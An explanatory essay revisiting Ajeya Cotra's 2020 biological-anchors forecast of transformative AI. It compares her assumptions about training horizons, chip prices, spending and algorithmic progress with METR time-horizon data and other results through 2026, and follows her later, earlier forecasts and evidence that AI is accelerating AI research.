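Filan asked Cotra what she could learn in the next five years that would change her weights on the anchors. She suggested training a model on a puzzle game like Baba Is You, in which the player pushes blocks around to reach a goal, and measuring how much computation the training took. A good player might need an hour for a hard level, and the game gives no score until the level is solved. She thought the hardest part would be making enough levels to train the model on.

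If the cost of training matched a horizon of 30 minutes or an hour, Cotra's formula would look right. If training was much cheaper, she would put a lot more weight on the short-horizon anchor. It wouldn't matter to her whether the model had learned logical reasoning or had learned how to learn.

The closest recent results come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that give the player no rules, no stated goal and no reward for partial progress. The score compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number people take when they first see the game. On the public games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% by itself. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised this to 95% without retraining the model. They had it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. With two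 Claude models, also without retraining, they reached 99%.

The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* also reports that the model finished a commercial puzzle game for $571 in tokens. That covers running the model, but Cotra's test concerns the cost of training it. These results make it more plausible that skills from other training carry over to games with very sparse feedback, but they don't show how much computation it would take to learn such games from their own rewards.

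Cotra guessed that teaching an ordinary network to pick up new video games would cost $200 million. She assumed a one-hour horizon, and her estimate came to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If training runs grew 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, they would have reached that amount in about 2024, so models that handle new games in 2026 are roughly on schedule. The match may be luck, because her estimate assumed a network with 3 billion parameters and even GPT-3 was almost 60 times larger.

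### METR's time horizon

Effective horizon length, which is how long a model works on a training task before it gets useful feedback, is different from METR's similarly named "time horizon", which is a property of a finished model. AI Futures Project considers Cotra's report the first discussion of horizons that it knows of, but says its own use of the term comes more directly from work by the researcher Richard Ngo.

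Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. Each AI model then attempts every task about eight times. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time, and the time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. When a model succeeds, it is usually much faster than a person, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for five hours.

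METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January she had predicted 24 hours for the best model at the end of the year, but by March she expected more than 100.

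In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A work-week horizon is already well above Cotra's January prediction, though short of her March one.

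This pace is about tenfold a year. An earlier post, *METR Time Horizons*, found the same rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon of any particular model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are weakest for the longest tasks. When METR tested Opus 4.6, it had timed people on only 5 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest.

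The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons vary between kinds of work, too. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks.

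AI also looks less capable on work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated for METR's benchmark are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The METR horizons are extrapolated from another index of AI ability, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

### Do these figures rule out the short-horizon anchor?

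In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds and was close to doing tasks that take a day, "so the 'seconds' anchor is ruled out."

A long METR horizon is compatible with the short-horizon anchor, because the two horizons measure different things. METR's is the length of the tasks a model can do, while the anchor's is how long feedback takes to arrive during training. The anchor predicts that a brain-sized model could become transformative through training in which feedback comes after seconds or minutes. Such a model might well be able to do tasks that take weeks. If a model reached a long METR horizon mostly through short-horizon training, that is evidence in the anchor's favor.

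AI Futures Project guesses that about 90% of training is predicting the next token and most of the rest is simple coding problems and short essays. If so, models' abilities do seem to extend well beyond the training horizon. But METR suggests that the faster growth in abilities since 2024 may come from reinforcement learning that rewards a model for the outcome of a whole task. Such training has a longer horizon, so the evidence doesn't clearly favor either view.

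A better test is whether developers have used as much computation as the anchor requires. The anchor's median estimate is 10^31 FLOP with 2020 methods. Starting from GPT-3's 10^23 and using Alexander's figure of 10.7-fold growth a year in effective compute, developers would reach about 1.5 × 10^29 after six years. That is almost 70 times too little, and at the same rate they would need nearly two more years. If effective compute goes far past 10^31 and the economy still hasn't changed, the short-horizon anchor will be hard to defend.

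### Do long tasks break into short ones?

Alexander also doubts that AI will need a horizon of years, because people can divide most projects into parts that take less than a year. He suggests that the average employee may not stay at an AI lab that long.

Cotra expanded on this argument in March 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the result of the last. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, but the parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project divides quite well, and teams nearly always split up projects that would take one person years. She suspects that many long software projects are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat."

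If that is right, AI agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size. Some would manage and divide up the work, while others would complete the pieces and keep careful records. Her colleague Tom Cunningham suggested that the time a large team would need might measure a task's difficulty better than the time one person would need. The two had been very similar for METR's tasks, which ran up to about 20 hours, but they could diverge quickly for longer ones. If Cunningham is right, horizons measured by one person's time should start to grow faster than exponentially.

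Cotra doesn't expect dividing long projects into shorter tasks to work completely. Projects benefit when everyone understands the bigger picture, and it might take two months to divide a six-month project into parts that people could do without that understanding. She also allows that a mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year may be doing a real year-long task.

The argument makes very long horizons look less necessary than they did in 2020, at least for software. But it is about dividing up work, whereas Cotra's original case for long horizons was about learning new skills. A manager that assigns tasks to a thousand agents still has to know which tasks are worth doing, and may need months to find out whether it chose well.

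METR's November results suggest that this is still a weakness. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Cotra's long-horizon anchor was meant to capture this difficulty.

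## From the computation needed to a median date of 2050

Cotra turned the anchors' compute requirements into a date by forecasting chip prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic progress. In her 2022 update, she called these forecasts simple trendlines that she "didn't put very much thought into."

### Chip prices and spending

Computing had become cheaper by 12 orders of magnitude over the previous 75 years. Cotra told Filan that chips seemed to be running out of room to improve, but that optical computing, which uses light, or some other new technique might keep the trend going. She guessed that the next 80 years would bring six more orders of magnitude, half as many as the previous 75 years had.

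Cotra started from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020 and assumed this would double about every 2.5 years. At a steady pace, growth would use up all six orders of magnitude of improvement in 50 years, so she used a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off. Filan pointed out that it is very hard to tell from the steep part of such a curve where it will flatten. Cotra's ceilings were guesses, but none takes effect until after about 2060, so they hardly change the probabilities before 2050.

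For willingness to spend, she started at $1 billion, which she already thought was a little low. Spending on the largest runs had recently been doubling every few months. She expected that to last about five more years and then slow to a doubling every 2.5 years, until spending reached 1% of GDP, roughly a trillion dollars, in about 2050. (Ten doublings turn a billion dollars into a trillion, so these dates only work if the $1 billion is for about 2025, after the fast phase.)

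Filan asked how anyone could forecast a company's spending, since it depends on what the company expects to get. Cotra had in mind developers who think they have a good chance of building some "crazy AI system" but aren't sure. Some critics found a trillion dollars absurdly high, while others said it would be rational to spend far more on transformative AI. If Cotra had continued working on the report, she would have looked at how much of the profit a company could keep, who would lend it the money, and how cautious people are with such large sums.

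### Algorithmic progress

Cotra said this was "probably the worst" of the three forecasts. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI. They retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the 2012 performance of AlexNet, an early deep-learning success, on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Across the six models, the computation needed halved about every 16 months. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the study and the rest of her reasoning.

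Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, Katja Grace's 2013 report on six areas, including games and factoring. She didn't examine it closely because most of it predated the deep-learning boom. Christiano, who knew the results, told her they were consistent with a halving time of 13 to 36 months.

She then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found. Researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark like ImageNet, but nobody had a transformative model to optimize, so gains would have to carry over from other tasks. A transformative model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She settled on roughly 30% a year, which halves the computation needed about every 2.5 years.

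This adjustment makes a big difference over a few decades. If the computation needed for training halved every 16 months, it would fall by a factor of about six million over 30 years, compared with only about 4,000 if it halved every 2.5 years.

Alexander thinks the bigger problem was the choice of task. Later research found that the measured rate of progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so there was less left to gain. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update also noticed that Hernandez and Brown had found faster progress for some reinforcement-learning systems and some transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3. Cotra had said that some readers would want to adjust the rate in the other direction, and these results, which come from her main source, are a reason to do so.

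She also had to set a limit on algorithmic progress for each anchor, and told Filan she had "basically nothing to go on." She assumed that the anchors that required less computation were already closer to the best possible, so she gave them less room to improve.

Filan asked how a smooth curve could represent a breakthrough, such as going from no computers to one computer. Cotra had made a small allowance for this by lowering the probability that none of the anchors is enough from 10% to 3% by 2100 and dividing the difference among the anchors in proportion to their weights. She kept their relative weights fixed, whereas someone who expected a breakthrough in human-like learning might raise the lifetime anchor's weight from 5% in 2020 to 50% by 2080.

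### The median and the changes she tried

With these inputs, the model gives a median of 2053, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She had the spreadsheet open during the interview and changed some of the numbers as Filan asked about them.

| Change | Probability of transformative AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending starts at $100 billion instead of $1 billion | Within five years | 3% | 10% |
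| Spending doubles every year instead of every 2.5 years | By 2036 | 20% | 25% |
| No algorithmic progress | By 2036 | 20% | 12% |
| No algorithmic progress | By 2100 | About 80% | 60% |
| Chance that no anchor is enough stays at 10% | By 2100 | About 80% | 70% |

(In 2022, Cotra recalled the original figure for 2036 as about 15%.)

If spending doubled every year, it would also reach 1% of GDP sooner, in about 2035 instead of 2050. Cotra said that a three-year doubling time would delay this to 2070. That looks like a slip, because adding six months to each of ten doublings should delay it by well under ten years, even if the economy keeps growing.

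A rough calculation shows where the 20% for 2036 comes from. If spending is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every 2.5 years, it reaches about $21 billion in 2036. By then a dollar buys about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, so the largest run is around 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Sixteen years of algorithmic progress at Cotra's rate multiply this by about 84, for an effective compute of 1.5 × 10^31 FLOP, which is close to the short-horizon anchor's median. The 20% therefore includes about half of that anchor's weight, most of the lifetime anchor's and a little of the others'.

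Removing algorithmic progress therefore makes a difference of only about two orders of magnitude by 2036, in a distribution that spans 22, so algorithmic progress looked like a fairly minor input. But neither Cotra nor Filan tried a faster rate of progress. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the same calculation would give about 8 × 10^36 FLOP by 2036. Anchors with 65% of the weight have medians below that, so the overall median would probably fall before 2036. None of the changes they did try had nearly that much effect.

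### How the inputs compare with the record

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a new version of the model that accounted for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later, John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Alexander reports Crox's comparison and also applies it to Cotra's model.

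| Input | Cotra's assumption | Record |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 10^17 in 2020, doubling every 2.5 years | Start nearly ten times too low, according to Cotra in 2022; growth close |
| Willingness to spend | Rises to 1% of GDP by about 2050 | Growth close so far |
| Length of training runs | Not modeled | Contributed to the growth in raw compute |
| Raw training compute | About 2.8x a year, implied by the figures below | 3.6x a year |
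| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x a year | 3.0x a year |
| Effective compute | 3.6x a year | 10.7x a year |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall in growth. Most of the rest comes from raw compute, partly because Cotra had left out the length of training runs. Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030 for AGI. Alexander thinks correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current forecasts.

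The gap would have kept widening. If spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed for the years after 2025, effective compute grows only about 2.3-fold a year. The 3.6x in the table probably reflects the fast early rise in spending.

Even at that slower rate, a tenfold error in the 2020 chip price shifts the forecast by less than three years, far less than an error in a growth rate does.

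### A 2026 training run in 2020 terms

Even threefold a year may be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. One way to see how much this matters is to ask how much computation the methods of 2020 would have needed to match a 10^26 FLOP training run from 2026.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain over six years | Equivalent in 2020 terms (FLOP) |
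|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | About 5 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 3x | 729 | 7 × 10^28 |
| 6x | About 47,000 | 5 × 10^30 |

The same run on the same chips could be almost anywhere in the lower part of Cotra's range. At 1.3x, it is well short of the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28. At 3x it is seven times that median, and at 6x it is about half of the short-horizon anchor's 10^31.

Cotra pointed out a weakness in this conversion, though, when she chose her slower rate. Progress on today's benchmarks may not reduce the computation needed to train a transformative model by the same factor. Nobody is going to train a 2020-style model with 5 × 10^30 FLOP to check whether it matches one from 2026. The larger estimates make 1.3x hard to defend, but they don't show how much closer each year's algorithms bring developers to a transformative model.

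### Single values for uncertain inputs

Hobbhahn's complaint that Cotra used single values instead of distributions looks stronger given these figures. A range of 1.3x to 3x a year for algorithmic improvement would have covered more than five orders of magnitude by 2036, and including it would have given more probability to the early years. Hobbhahn also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, although he had two more years of data.

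The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even the computation in the evolution anchor becomes affordable. Alexander thinks this misses the model's contribution, an estimate of when there will be enough computation. AGI also seems to be on track to arrive before Moore's law breaks down.

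nostalgebraist mentioned briefly that the forecast for algorithms was based on a single study of image classifiers. The broader point, that a complicated model can depend on one or two guesses, was right. Cotra said she had spent the least time on one of the guesses, and it was the one that mattered most.

Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis, with distributions for these inputs, could have identified the problem. The analysis would have helped only if the distribution for algorithms had been wide enough to include threefold progress.

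### Cotra's later forecasts

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to about 2040. She put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Her most important reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. Now she thought it would only need to automate most machine-learning research, because the resulting systems could soon help build others that automate the rest of science. Such a model might be smaller, and it might not need the long-horizon training she had thought necessary for learning new skills efficiently. She also gave more weight to simply scaling up language models to roughly brain size. Some of the ten-year change therefore came from a change in what she was forecasting, rather than in how fast she thought AI was improving.

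One reader found it odd that Cotra's probability of transformative AI rose by almost 4 percentage points a year before 2040 and by only 1 point a year in the decade after. Cotra replied that spending could grow quickly in the 2020s because it started from a low level, but that it couldn't keep growing that fast forever. If the boom ended without producing transformative AI, each later year would add less computation and so less probability.

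She also worried about her own incentives. Changing her forecast a lot would make her earlier work look less reasonable, which might lead her to update too slowly. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and she heard much more criticism that her forecast was too late than that it was too early.

While still advising Open Philanthropy, Cotra told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that she expected AI to outperform the best human experts at all remote work "probably in the early 2030s." In January 2026, on Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. She gave a 5% chance that AI would beat the top expert in every field by then.

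Some forecasters, including people she considered more bullish than herself, told her that 10% was a bit high. In March, after new models had made her January forecasts for software look too cautious, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that 10% seemed about right again. She still thought AI lacked research judgment and creativity, and that full automation was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026. But she no longer saw a solid trend she could extrapolate to rule out full automation in the near term.

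Cotra (2026) gave a rougher sequence in *Six milestones for AI automation*, published in April. She expected that within a couple of years AI would be able to make at least some progress in AI research with no humans involved. A couple of years later, AI labor would matter more to that research than human labor. Within another year, which works out to about 2031, humans would only get in the way. After that, AI would still have to take over the production of chips, power and everything else it runs on.

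None of these is the same as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, so they can't be compared directly with 2050. Cotra notes that when forecasts are only a few years out, changing the definition of powerful AI can double or triple the median time remaining. Still, she now expects the hardest intellectual part of the transition about 20 years before her original median date for the whole transition.

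### AI speeding up AI research

Cotra's 2020 model assumes that algorithms improve at a rate that depends only on the year. But better AI can help researchers find better algorithms, and income from AI products can pay for more research. Cotra acknowledged in 2022 that her forecasts left out these feedback loops, and Davidson's version added them.

By November 2026, METR had spent several months investigating how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up the company's research. It estimated that capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The public version of METR's report leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including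 its reasons for crediting AI.

Cotra (2026), who wasn't involved in the investigation, worked out what this would mean for the researchers in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on training compute and algorithms. If overall progress becomes twice as fast while compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

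Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computation for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the labor needed grows with the square of the speedup, so making algorithmic progress two to three times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Since each new idea is harder to find than the last, the boost from AI has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra guesses that the current boost is about tenfold, which she compares to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside.

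Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times, surprisingly close to the estimate. But the estimate is sensitive to its starting point. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range, the same reasoning gives a far smaller boost. Cotra had also told Wiblin about an earlier METR trial in which AI tools slowed software developers down, so a large effect on research is recent.

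Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, calls it a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. Such an explosion depends on whether AI's improvements to itself would keep accelerating without more computing power.

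Lifland and colleagues now all expect that, unless people deliberately slow AI progress, companies will probably prefer by the end of 2027 to rely on AIs alone for research rather than on the world's best human researchers. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, who has moved less far, gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.
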